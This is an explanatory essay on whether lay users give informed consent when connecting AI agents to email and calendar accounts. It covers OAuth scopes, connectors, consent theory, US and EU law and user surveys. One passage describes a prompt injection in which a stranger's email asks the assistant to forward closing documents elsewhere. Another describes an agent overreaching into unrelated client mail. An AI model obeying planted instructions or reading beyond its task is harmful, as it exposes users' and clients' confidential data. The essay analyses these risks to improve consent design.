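# Informed consent when non-experts give AI agents access to their accounts

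## What a person authorises when connecting an AI agent to an account

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as reading mail or sending a message. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both work this way once a user connects them to an outside account, and many of the people who do this have no technical training. Suppose a real estate agent named Ruth wants an AI assistant to schedule showings. The assistant would read buyers' requests to see a house and sellers' replies about which hours suit them, then find a time on her calendar. To set this up, Ruth clicks Connect, signs in to the Google account she uses for work, reads or skips a page about what the assistant will be able to do with her mail and calendar, and clicks Allow.

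Ruth is the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI agent acts. She is a lay principal because she has no professional software background. Whether her click amounts to informed delegation depends first on what it authorises, which is much more than help with showings.

When a person clicks to connect an agent, the account provider grants it access through OAuth, a standard for giving another program limited access without sharing the password. Google warns users that a company holding their password has full access to their account, so OAuth is safer than sharing the password. How much safer depends on the scopes, which are the named permissions within the grant.

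### The OAuth flow from request to revocation

When Ruth clicks Connect, the assistant's software opens her browser at a Google address and passes along a request. According to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, the request includes an identifier for the application, a return address and a list of scopes, which the developer chose in advance. Google advises developers to request each scope only when a feature needs it. For example, an app that can save events should wait until the user presses "Add to Calendar" before requesting access to the calendar. If a developer requested everything up front, Ruth's screen would not show that this went against Google's advice.

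Google then checks who she is and displays the consent screen, where she allows or refuses the requested scopes. The screen shows the application's name and logo, its privacy policy and terms, and a summary of the access (Google, *How user authorization works*). If the application requests more than one scope beyond basic sign-in, she can approve some and refuse others (Google, *How to handle granular permissions*). Google (2025) extended that choice to Workspace add-ons and to web apps made with its Apps Script tool, so she can, for example, give a script access to her spreadsheets but not her forms.

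Ruth may not get to choose which scopes to grant if her brokerage runs its mail on Google Workspace, Google's version for organisations. If an administrator marks an app as "Trusted", users skip the item-by-item screen and the app receives either all the scopes it requested or none. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* advises administrators to mark Claude as "Trusted" if their users find it blocked. An administrator who does this just to get the connection working may therefore also remove users' ability to grant only part of the request.

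The consent screen does not show which messages the software will open or why, and it often does not show how long access will last. *The Authorization Interface*, a guide for developers who build such screens, recommends stating the duration, even if only to say that access lasts until the user revokes it. Google's description of its own consent window includes no general statement of this kind, though some Google products let the user set a time limit.

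Once Ruth clicks Allow, Google sends the software a code, which the software exchanges for two tokens, credentials it uses in place of a password. The software sends the access token with every request to her mailbox or calendar. In Google's sample response, that token lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour. The refresh token lets the software get a new access token when the old one expires. Ruth doesn't see either token; at most, she sees the word "Connected".

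A single click can give software lasting access, because software with offline access can refresh its access token without prompting the user, "including when the user is not present", in Google's words. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) note in *OAuthHub* that most providers cancel an app's access only if the app has not accessed the user's data for six months. An assistant that checks for showing requests every morning will never reach that limit.

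Each time the software uses the account, Google's server checks whether the token's scopes cover that operation on that kind of data. A token for the calendar does not give access to the contacts list. But Google cannot check whether the operation is what Ruth asked for, because it has no information about her request. The software can also use the account when she is away from her desk. OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that starts when new mail arrives in a connected Gmail account, which for Ruth could be while she is driving between houses.

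She can end the access by clicking "Remove access" on the page of linked apps in her Google account, or by disconnecting the account inside the assistant. Either step stops future access but does not delete what the software has already copied. Google tells users that they may need to ask the other company to delete their data, and OpenAI states that disconnecting a Google app does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories.

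### Four scopes in Google's words

The table lists four scopes that an assistant like Ruth's might request. The mail descriptions come from Google's current list for developers. The calendar description comes from Google's code reference, and Google's calendar guide uses the same wording. Ruth may see shorter descriptions, since the consent screen shows a summary.

| Scope | Google's description | What software can do with it |
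| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only mail (gmail.readonly) | "View your email messages and settings." | Search and open any message in the mailbox, old or new. It cannot send, change or delete anything. |
| Mail modify (gmail.modify) | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account." | Read everything, write and send as Ruth, change labels, move mail to the trash. It cannot erase mail immediately, bypassing the trash. |
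| Full mail access | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail." | All of the above, and erase messages at once with no stop in the trash. |
| Full calendar access (calendar) | "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access" | Read and change Ruth's own calendars and those that colleagues have shared with her, within her rights on them. |

Permission to "permanently delete" mail makes only a small difference. Google tells developers to request full mail access only if they must bypass the trash, because narrower scopes cover every other action. For Ruth, the larger step is from the first row to the second, where software can write to her clients under her name. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), ChatGPT requests gmail.modify for mail and, for the calendar, a scope that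 Google describes as "View and edit events on all your calendars."

Careful reading helps only to a point, because a permission's description can change while its name stays the same. In a 2021 edition of its code reference, Google described gmail.modify as "View and modify but not delete your email" and did not mention sending. Today's description begins with reading, composing and sending, and omits the word "modify".

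No scope on the Gmail list limits an outside program to one thread, one client or one month. Li and colleagues give the example of a travel feature that extracts itineraries from flight confirmations. Its developer has to request access to all of a user's mail because no narrower Gmail scope would work. The calendar list has narrower scopes. One covers only "View your availability in your calendars", and another covers events on calendars the user owns. A showing scheduler could probably work with just those two, without touching the office's shared calendars.

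Google also sorts the mail scopes by sensitivity. Read-only access to the whole mailbox is in the most tightly controlled class, "restricted", along with full mail access. Permission only to send mail is one class lower, which may surprise a lay reader. Developers who store restricted data on their servers must pass a security assessment. This gives Ruth some assurance about how the company protects her mail, but the assessment doesn't cover whether the agent needs access to all of it to schedule a showing.

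### Connectors, the Model Context Protocol and permission prompts

A connector links an AI agent to one outside service and sits between the token and the language model. It gives the model a list of tools. Anthropic's *Gmail* listing includes search_threads, get_thread, reply, forward, send_message and create_filter. The model reads the tools' descriptions and writes a structured call to one of them. The surrounding software uses the token to carry out the call and returns the result to the model, which may then choose another tool, so one question from a user can set off a chain of calls. The tool list also limits what the model can do. If a connector has no sending tool, the model cannot send mail through it, even if the token permits sending.

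The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for offering tools to AI agents, so a service can build one set of tools for different assistants. The program that offers the tools is an MCP server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. Gmail MCP servers differ in where they run and who owns the OAuth grant, according to *ChatGPT Gmail Connector vs MCP*, a guide by Muhammad from the email software company Nylas. The company named on Ruth's consent screen could therefore be the server's operator rather than the maker of her assistant. *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, by Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez of the internet company Cloudflare, explains that an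 MCP server might request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use all of them, although most users would not want that. Cloudflare now lets developers mark scopes as optional so that users can deselect them, but its consent screen still grants the full set by default.

After the account is connected, permission prompts ask the user to allow or refuse individual actions as the agent works. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny it or allow it once. Some cards also offer "Always allow", which approves that kind of action in advance. Products differ in when they prompt and which options they offer. It matters a great deal whether the prompts cover reading. Under ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting, the assistant asks before it makes changes, such as sending a message, but can open a client's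 mortgage letter without asking.

### Account grant, product setting and task

When Ruth clicks Allow, she sets the account grant, which is the set of operations Google's servers will accept from the assistant's software. The assistant's maker controls the product settings, which determine which of those operations the software attempts and which wait for her approval. Ruth also gives the assistant a task, such as "find a time on Saturday for the Okafors to see the house on Elm Street". One click can make the grant, the settings and the task look like a single permission, but they can differ greatly in what they allow.

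Anthropic's help page for its Google connectors warns users that Google's consent screen mentions permission to send mail, but adds that by default, outside a setting called Auto mode, Claude sends mail only with the user's explicit approval. Both statements are accurate, because Google's screen describes the access token and Anthropic's reassurance describes a product setting. Changing that setting would not alter the token. OpenAI makes this explicit for ChatGPT, stating that changing an app permission does not revoke access the user has already granted at the provider.

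A connector's capabilities and approval settings can also change. Earlier documentation from Anthropic said the Gmail connector could read and search mail but not send or modify it. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported that sending had been added. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described approval before each sent message as the default and did not mention Auto mode. In the current version, Auto mode lets such actions run without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

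After a change like that, Ruth would see a new consent screen only if the new feature needs a scope she has not yet granted. OpenAI notes that users may have to reconnect when a newly enabled action requires an additional scope. If her earlier grant already covers the action, OAuth does not require Google to ask her again. The Gmail connection in xAI's Grok assistant starts with read-only access and requests wider scopes as administrators enable writing and sending, so its consent screen tells users more about what the product currently does.

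The task is the hardest of these to enforce. Anthropic writes that Claude accesses connected data only when a request requires it, and retrieves the minimum needed. This is a commitment about the product's behaviour, which the token does not enforce. If the assistant went on from the Okafors' thread to read a divorcing seller's correspondence, that would be overreach, meaning an action or data access beyond the task the user gave. The scopes would still permit it, and Google's server would accept the request like any other. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide authorisation at each tool call by checking whether the person delegated that particular action for that particular task, which a valid credential does not establish.

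### Why an agent widens the gap

Overly broad scopes are an old problem in conventional apps. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace and found that 50 of them, or 81 per cent, requested more access than their functions required. The percentage is an estimate because the researchers had no source code and inferred each app's needs from its description, with two of them labelling the apps independently. The method requires a description from which an outsider can work out what data the software needs, and agents mostly lack one.

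The calendar-scheduling service Cronofy needs Google's full calendar scope to create calendars, and that scope also permits deleting them. Cronofy tells worried customers that it has no code that can delete a calendar. Customers are still relying on a promise, because Cronofy could add such code later, but someone at the company would have to decide to write the feature, test it and release it to everyone.

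An agent can do new things without a new release. Its developer supplies a set of general tools, and the model chooses among them after the user has consented, based on what the user types and what earlier calls returned. In its listing for the Gmail connector, Anthropic offers to help users "stay on top of your inbox", which could require opening any message. Li and colleagues propose that developers declare in advance which data an app needs and when. They found this workable because nearly all the apps they studied needed data only at installation, when the user did something, or on a schedule. A developer could declare when an agent will run, but declaring which messages it will need is much harder because the developer does not know what the user will ask.

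The text an agent reads can also influence its choices. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in material the agent will process, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Ruth might, for example, receive an email from a supposed buyer with a line asking the assistant to forward recent closing documents to another address. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because strangers can put instructions in an inbox the agent has permission to read, and the agent then acts on them with the user's authority. The sender needs neither Ruth's password nor her token. If the assistant complies, Google receives a request to forward a message, with valid credentials and within the scopes Ruth approved. If Ruth is asked to approve the request first, she may stop it, provided she notices the unfamiliar address.

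### The showing scheduler in numbers

As an invented but plausible example, suppose Ruth has kept 25 messages a day, 250 days a year, for her six years in business. The token can reach all 37,500 messages in her mailbox. The task needs only the six in the thread about the Okafors' Saturday showing, or one in every 6,250.

If Ruth closes 20 sales a year and represents one household in each, the mailbox also covers 120 past clients, none of whom has a stake in Saturday's showing. Their emails would include offers, inspection reports, loan approvals and perhaps a note on the lowest price a seller would take. Her licence obliges her to keep some of this confidential. Including the household on the other side of each sale brings the total to 240 households, and only Ruth saw the consent screen.

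The assistant will open more messages than its task requires but fewer than it can reach. Suppose it searches for "Saturday showing" and opens 15 threads of six messages each to find the right one. It has then read 90 messages, possibly from a dozen clients, when the task required only the six in the right thread. This can happen in an ordinary mailbox search, without an attack or a malfunction.

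A narrower mail scope would give Ruth only limited protection. Switching from gmail.modify to gmail.readonly would prevent the assistant from writing to the wrong client, but she would have to send the replies herself, and the assistant could still read all 37,500 messages. Google also has a scope limited to labels and headers, but the assistant needs to read the body of a request to schedule a showing. The scopes cannot restrict the assistant to part of the mailbox, so Ruth would have to separate the messages herself, for instance by opening another account for showing requests and connecting the assistant only to that one. At 40 requests a month and six messages per request, the assistant could read 240 messages at the end of the first month.

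## What would make the authorisation informed, in ethics and in law

A very broad permission can still be informed. Some people who sign powers of attorney covering everything they own know exactly what they are doing. So Ruth's click is not uninformed just because her assistant can reach 37,500 messages and needs only six. Whether it was informed depends on the standard used. In medical ethics, where most of the theory began, the standard is what the person understood, while in US contract law it is mostly what she did.

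### Autonomous authorisation

Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. Effective consent is consent that complies with an institution's rules, such as a signed form in a hospital's files. Autonomous authorisation happens when a person intentionally authorises someone else to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Either can occur without the other. A patient who signs a form without reading it may have given effective consent but not autonomous authorisation. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation even if the law gives her signature no effect.

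Authorising also requires more than complying with a request. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises an act takes responsibility for it and gives someone else her authority to carry it out. A user who clicks Allow just to get to her calendar may have done neither.

Faden and Beauchamp require only "substantial" understanding, because nobody understands every relevant fact about an operation or a piece of software. The person must grasp what is material to her decision and know that she is authorising something. Ruth need not know what a refresh token is, but she would probably want to know that the assistant can still open her mail next spring. She would certainly want to know that it can write to clients under her name and open the email in which a seller gives his lowest price. Google's phrase "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" covers the writing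 fairly plainly, but Ruth has to infer that it also covers the seller's email.

Google's servers hold a record of her grant. It is good evidence of effective consent and almost no evidence of autonomous authorisation.

### Conditions a designer could check

In *Informed Consent Online* (2000), Friedman, Felten and Millett turned informed consent into five conditions for software. Friedman, Howe and Felten added a sixth, minimal distraction, in their 2002 work on the Mozilla browser.

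| Condition | What it requires | Ruth's consent screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Accurate information about what will happen, why, and who will have the data | Names the application and the operations; leaves out which messages and why |
| Comprehension | The person interprets the disclosure correctly | Collects no evidence either way |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or manipulates the person | She can cancel, unless her brokerage expects her to use the tool |
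| Competence | She has the capacity to decide | Almost certainly met, since this means capacity and not technical skill |
| Agreement | A clear chance to accept or decline, which stays open | Buttons now; removal later, on a different page |
| Minimal distraction | The other conditions hold without pulling her away from her work | One page, once; later permission prompts put this under strain |

Comprehension is the hardest to observe. Friedman and her collaborators suggest checking whether the person can restate the disclosure in her own words and whether she can apply it to a hypothetical event. The second check is better here because Ruth could repeat "it can read my emails" without having thought about any particular email. If she can say whether the assistant could open a 2021 inspection report while looking for Saturday's showing, she understands something about what it can access.

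Minimal distraction also conflicts with the rest of the list. Disclosing more, or checking that the user understood, demands attention from someone who connected the agent to avoid work. The model includes no rule for weighing distraction against disclosure and comprehension, so the designer has to choose one.

### Consent as a waiver, and whose it is to give

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a waiver of norms that already apply. It is normally wrong to cut a person open. A patient's consent waives that norm for a particular operation by a particular team, but other norms still apply. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out still has a claim to competent surgery.

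What Ruth waives also depends on how somebody described the act to her. Agreeing to something does not mean agreeing to everything it turns out to involve. A man who gives blood for an iron test has not agreed to an HIV test, although one vial would be enough for both. If Ruth agreed to let the assistant "schedule showings", she did not agree to let it open a divorcing seller's correspondence, even though the permission scope covers it.

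Manson and O'Neill also object to treating consent as a transfer of information, in which a form works better the more it contains. They ask instead whether the communication is intelligible, accurate and relevant to this person's decision. A longer list of scopes would not obviously help Ruth.

The waiver account is the most useful of the three for client data because it raises the question of whose norm is being waived. Ruth can waive her own expectation that a software company stays out of her mail, but not the seller's expectation that she keeps his lowest price to herself, because that norm protects him. Similarly, a building contractor who keeps homeowners' alarm codes and holiday dates in his inbox lacks the standing to consent on their behalf, even if he understands every permission scope perfectly.

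A fair objection is that nobody writes to 240 households before changing email provider or switching on a spam filter, and nobody thinks the clients are wronged. But people who email a business expect it to use ordinary office services, which handle the mail for narrow purposes. The objection therefore depends on whether an AI agent is more like a spam filter or a new employee. An agent that reads on its own initiative and writes back seems closer to the employee. Ruth could properly let an employee into her files, within limits, partly because the employee would owe duties of confidence. Occupational rules settle some of these cases by requiring the client's consent.

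### The sceptical case and a partial reply

Some privacy scholars think that even a well-designed screen can't make consent informed. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) lists four obstacles: people don't read notices, those who read them often don't understand them, those who understand them often lack the background to judge the consequences, and those who have the background still decide badly in predictable ways.

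Even a perfectly rational reader would face what Solove calls structural problems. There are too many companies to manage one by one, and harm often comes from combining pieces of data that each looked harmless. A stranger would learn little from one email in Ruth's mailbox about a late mortgage payment, but six years of such emails could show which of 240 households are short of money.

Barocas and Nissenbaum add, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and including them makes it too long to read. They also point out that what some people disclose can expose others who disclosed nothing. On their account, medical consent works as well as it does because professional duties and institutional oversight support it. These protect patients far more than the signature does, whereas companies online rely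 almost entirely on the user's click.

The reply is that this argument is strongest against a single agreement to open-ended use. It is weaker against a question such as "Send this message to the Okafors?", which concerns one action with a visible consequence, arrives when the user is thinking about the matter, and is easy to refuse. *From Chat to Agent* (2026), a conference paper from the Turkish research institute TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, partly supports this reply. It calls consent "structurally broken" across services built on language models, but the repairs it proposes are themselves forms of consent: explanations given during use, permissions limited to a task, and AI tools that help guard the user's privacy. This argument supports a design but leaves open whether people would use it well.

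Solove could reply that many narrow choices add up to the same problem of scale. If each of Ruth's 40 monthly showing requests produced two prompts, she would answer 960 prompts a year for this task alone. She could also withdraw the agent's permission to send emails, but not the emails it had already sent.

So the reply works only for some choices. A choice can carry real weight if it is narrow, timely and revocable, but giving an agent access to an account is only revocable, and imperfectly so. Solove's later *Murky Consent* (2024) argues that most privacy consent is close to a fiction, so it should confer only a weak licence, and the company should still have duties not to betray the person's expectations or expose her to unreasonable risk. That seems about right for access to a mailbox.

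### Actions the agent has not yet chosen

People often consent to a range of actions without knowing each one in advance. For that consent to be informed, they need to know where the range ends and how the other party will choose within it. Donors to biobanks, for example, often agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet, on the understanding that an ethics committee will review each one. On a stricter view, nobody can give informed consent to an action that does not yet exist, because there is nothing to be informed about, but that would also rule out hiring an assistant or letting a surgeon deal with whatever she finds.

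Agency law, the body of law on acting for someone else, has well-developed rules for human assistants. Suppose Ruth hires an assistant, Marcus, gives him her mailbox password and tells him to set up Saturday's showings. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), Marcus has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Ruth wants, based on what she has communicated to him. The password also lets him open the divorcing seller's file, but he has no authority to do so. An OAuth token records only what its holder can access, not what the holder has authority to do.

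Marcus also owes Ruth loyalty, care and confidentiality. She can question him, dismiss him or sue him. Her open-ended instruction is reasonable largely because she has these protections.

None of this applies to the AI agent itself. A comment in the Restatement states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrumentality of the people who use it. The program's maker may owe Ruth duties under its contract or under general law, but the program itself owes her no duty of loyalty. A developer can build partial substitutes, such as a short tool list, approval before sending and a log she can read. Some of these restrain software more reliably than a duty restrains Marcus, who might snoop. But they do not give the program reliable judgement about what Ruth would want, and a stranger's email can mislead it about that in ways that would rarely fool a competent human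 assistant.

Ruth can therefore consent in advance without knowing exactly which actions the agent will take, provided she can describe the range: looking for requests for showings, proposing times, and adding the agreed time to her calendar. It is hard to see how she could give informed consent to whatever a model might do with all her messages.

### Contract law and electronic agents

A contract requires much less. American courts generally apply an objective test of assent, judging people by their outward conduct, usually regardless of what they understood. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set out the test for terms that a website user has not read. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice, and the user must unambiguously show assent, for example by clicking a button.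 The company lost because its notice was in tiny grey type. If the notice had been conspicuous and the button clearly tied to it, users who understood none of the terms could still have been bound.

The rule has a decent justification, since the other party cannot know what a person has read or understood, and people could not rely on contracts if others could escape them by not reading them. But under this rule, an enforceable click is not evidence that the person understood the terms. The assistant's maker could hold Ruth to its terms of service even where Faden and Beauchamp would say she had not authorised anything.

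Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates or responds to actions without review by an individual. If Ruth's assistant books a $450 photo shoot through a photographer's automated system, she may well owe the money before she hears of the booking.

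Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so Ruth keeps ordinary defences. The Act's special rule on errors, in Section 10, would help her less. It lets an individual undo certain mistakes made in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent if the system offered no chance to correct them, but it gives no similar right to a person whose own agent made the mistake. The drafters had preset programs in mind. In their official comment, they foresaw that agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

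### GDPR consent

European data protection law comes much closer to the ethical standard. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, an organisation relying on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. The request must be intelligible, in plain language and distinguishable from other matters. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

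An estate agent in Dublin who connects the same assistant would have some grounds for complaint if the company relied on her consent. The permission to "Read, compose, and send emails" describes an operation but gives no specific purpose. She granted access on a page that opened in front of her, but to withdraw it she has to know that a settings page exists and find it. If her employer told her to connect the tool, European regulators would doubt that she chose freely, because employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing consequences.

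Her click on Allow is not automatically GDPR consent, though, because consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A company may rely on another, such as the need to perform its contract with her.

Her consent does not count as her clients' consent, because the definition in Article 4(11) of the GDPR covers data "relating to him or her", meaning the person who consents. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this problem in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. A customer who shares her bank records also shares the names of people who paid her, whom the board calls silent parties. The board accepted that a provider might handle their data on the basis of legitimate interests, within what those people would reasonably expect and not for unrelated purposes. The same reasoning could justify letting an AI agent read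 a buyer's email to answer it, but using that email for another client's business would be harder to justify.

### The open banking disclosure

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 7, but in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule, 12 CFR part 1033, with detailed consent requirements for sharing bank data with other companies. A company seeking access must give the consumer a separate authorisation disclosure and obtain her signature on it. The disclosure names the company and the bank, describes the product she asked for, lists the categories of data and explains how to revoke access. It also states how long collection should last, which cannot exceed a year unless she authorises it again. The company must certify that it will collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the product.

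Ruth's consent screen lists the names and the categories, but it doesn't tie access to a product she requested, limit it to what that product needs or set an expiry date. Those terms would narrow her grant from a whole mailbox to email about showings. The bank rule covers a simpler case because access to account data is typically read-only, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), while an assistant like Ruth's also writes.

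Banks and the companies that want their data cannot yet rely on the rule. The first compliance date was to be 1 April 2026, but a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsiders it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). In August 2026 the bureau sent a new proposal for White House review without publishing its substance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). As part of the reconsideration, the bureau asked in 2025 for comment on whether the rule's consent requirements were effective, according to DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025). Another open issue, listed on the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* page, is who counts as a "representative" entitled to request data on a consumer's behalf. A narrow definition could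 prevent an AI company from collecting a customer's bank data even if the customer clicked to authorise it.

### Whether the platform must also agree

So far, the permission that matters has been the account holder's and her clients'. Amazon contends that an AI agent also needs the platform's permission. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop sending agents to "covertly intrude" into the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued Perplexity the next month under the federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar California statute.

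On 9 March 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. It found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it, regardless of what customers had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit let a platform revoke an outside company's access even though users had consented.

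On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction without resolving the dispute over permission. The statute punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges considered who was accessing Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains their reasoning. Comet runs on the customer's machine and fetches Amazon's pages like any browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The court treated the Assistant, however advanced, as "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

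The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically right. But ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation. They ruled only on how likely Amazon was to succeed on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, could lead to a different ruling.

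Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then turned to contract law for its next two moves, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. A popup told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

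Perplexity's win leaves customers more exposed than the headlines suggest. The opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and if the customer is the one accessing the site, she is also the one who accepted those terms. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, which is still an open question.

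Ruth's Gmail connection differs from the Amazon case in both respects that mattered. A connector's servers may contact Google's directly, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would not obviously protect the assistant's maker. But the maker needs that protection less, because Google agreed to the access when it issued the token. Ruth would be closer to the Amazon case if she let a browser agent use her account on a property-listing database. Her permission might protect the agent's maker from liability under the hacking statutes, but she could still be breaking the database's rules, possibly without having read them.

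### Five tests

Contract law can hold Ruth to a click that fails every ethical standard above, so a binding click and an informed one need separate tests. Understanding, freedom to refuse and ease of withdrawal come in degrees. The right to grant access does not grow with understanding, and a principal who lacks it needs somebody else's agreement or a rule that permits the disclosure. An authorisation counts as informed delegation to the extent that the principal meets these tests:

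- She knows the reach. She can tell which data the agent can open, which actions it can take and for how long, and can apply that to a case nobody has shown her.
- She knows the consequences, including what a mistake or a stranger's planted instruction could do to her and her clients, and which commitments the agent could make in her name.
- She could refuse all or part of the request without losing her job or an unrelated service.
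- She can withdraw about as easily as she agreed, and knows what the company will keep afterwards.
- She had the right to grant it, given her clients' claims to confidentiality and the terms of the platform that holds the account.

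## Surveys and interviews on what people know about access they have granted

Ruth has to remember that she connected an assistant before she can know how much of her accounts it can access. The best evidence on how well people remember the apps they have connected predates AI agents. In spring 2021, Balash, Wu and colleagues asked Google users which outside apps they had linked to their accounts, and then had some of them look at the real list (*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, 2021). The apps were conventional ones, such as calendar tools, file converters and games, but they held the same kind of OAuth grant as Ruth's assistant.

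### Forgotten grants

The first survey had 432 respondents, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Answering from memory, 89 per cent said they had used single sign-on, which means logging in to another site with a Google account, and 52 per cent said they had given a third-party app access to their Google account.

For the second survey, 214 of the first survey's participants came back and installed a browser extension that read Google's "Apps with access to your account" page on their own computers. It found at least one third-party app on 143 accounts. Half of those people had three or more, and one had 49. The apps had had access for 285 days on average, and the oldest grant was almost seven years old.

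Participants' memories of granting access were often unreliable. Ninety-five of the returning participants had told the researchers that they had never given an app such access or weren't sure whether they had. The list showed that 52 of them had.

Balash and colleagues then asked the 143 people with apps about up to three of them: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third could not recall authorising at least one of these apps, and 49 per cent had not known that at least one could access data in their Google account. Of the 345 apps judged in all, participants remembered authorising 269 and did not know that 116 could access their data. For at least 40 apps, therefore, the participant remembered connecting the app but did not know it could access their data. This is more worrying for Ruth than forgetting, because she is unlikely to forget an assistant she uses every day.

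Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access to their account. Another participant, looking at the entry for the question-and-answer site Quora, wrote, "I didn't know that they could see and download my contacts."

After seeing the list, 43 per cent of participants with linked apps wanted to remove at least one, and 52 per cent wanted to change what at least one could access. Google's page let them remove an app but not, at that time, individual permissions. Yet about 80 per cent said they rarely or never reviewed the apps on their account, so they had little chance to use the removal option. Nearly all participants (95 per cent) said that looking at the page had helped them understand what was linked.

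### Worry and reach

Of the six most common permissions in the study, participants were most concerned about "See your personal info, including any personal info you've made publicly available", although others gave broader access. For the other five, more than 70 per cent of answers were "not concerned" or "slightly concerned", and those five included permission to read, send and permanently delete all of a person's Gmail. Participants were least concerned about permission to edit their calendar.

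Participants rated the Gmail permission as the most necessary of the six, which is reasonable because a mail program needs access to mail. Vague wording probably counted against the "personal info" permission, since several people complained that they couldn't tell what it covered. But Balash and colleagues also noticed people extending their trust in Google to any app that connects through it. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google", although no such partnership existed. Only eleven comments expressed this view, so the evidence is only suggestive.

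Ruth could easily reason the same way, since her assistant does need to read mail to schedule showings and the request does appear on a Google page. But she can't tell from either fact whether her sellers would object.

Almost nine in ten participants wanted to be able to mark particular emails, contacts or calendar events as off limits to apps, which no Gmail scope on Google's list allows. Just over half wanted apps to ask for approval every time they accessed the account, though probably few would have liked this in practice. If Ruth's assistant opens 90 messages to arrange one showing, as in the earlier example, she could face 90 prompts.

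### Predicting the answer

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) responds to that burden by proposing software that learns a person's permission decisions and then makes them for that person. To see whether those decisions are regular enough to learn, the researchers asked 203 US adults to imagine training a future personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, such as giving a Social Security number to a tax service. One question could involve several kinds of data, each needing its own decision. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need, and they warned participants in every question that this might happen.

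Answers varied a good deal with the context. These are the choices for data that the task did need, for a few of the tools:

| Tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Refuse, but ask next time | Never share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film database | 58.3% | 33.7% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Work calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Work email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
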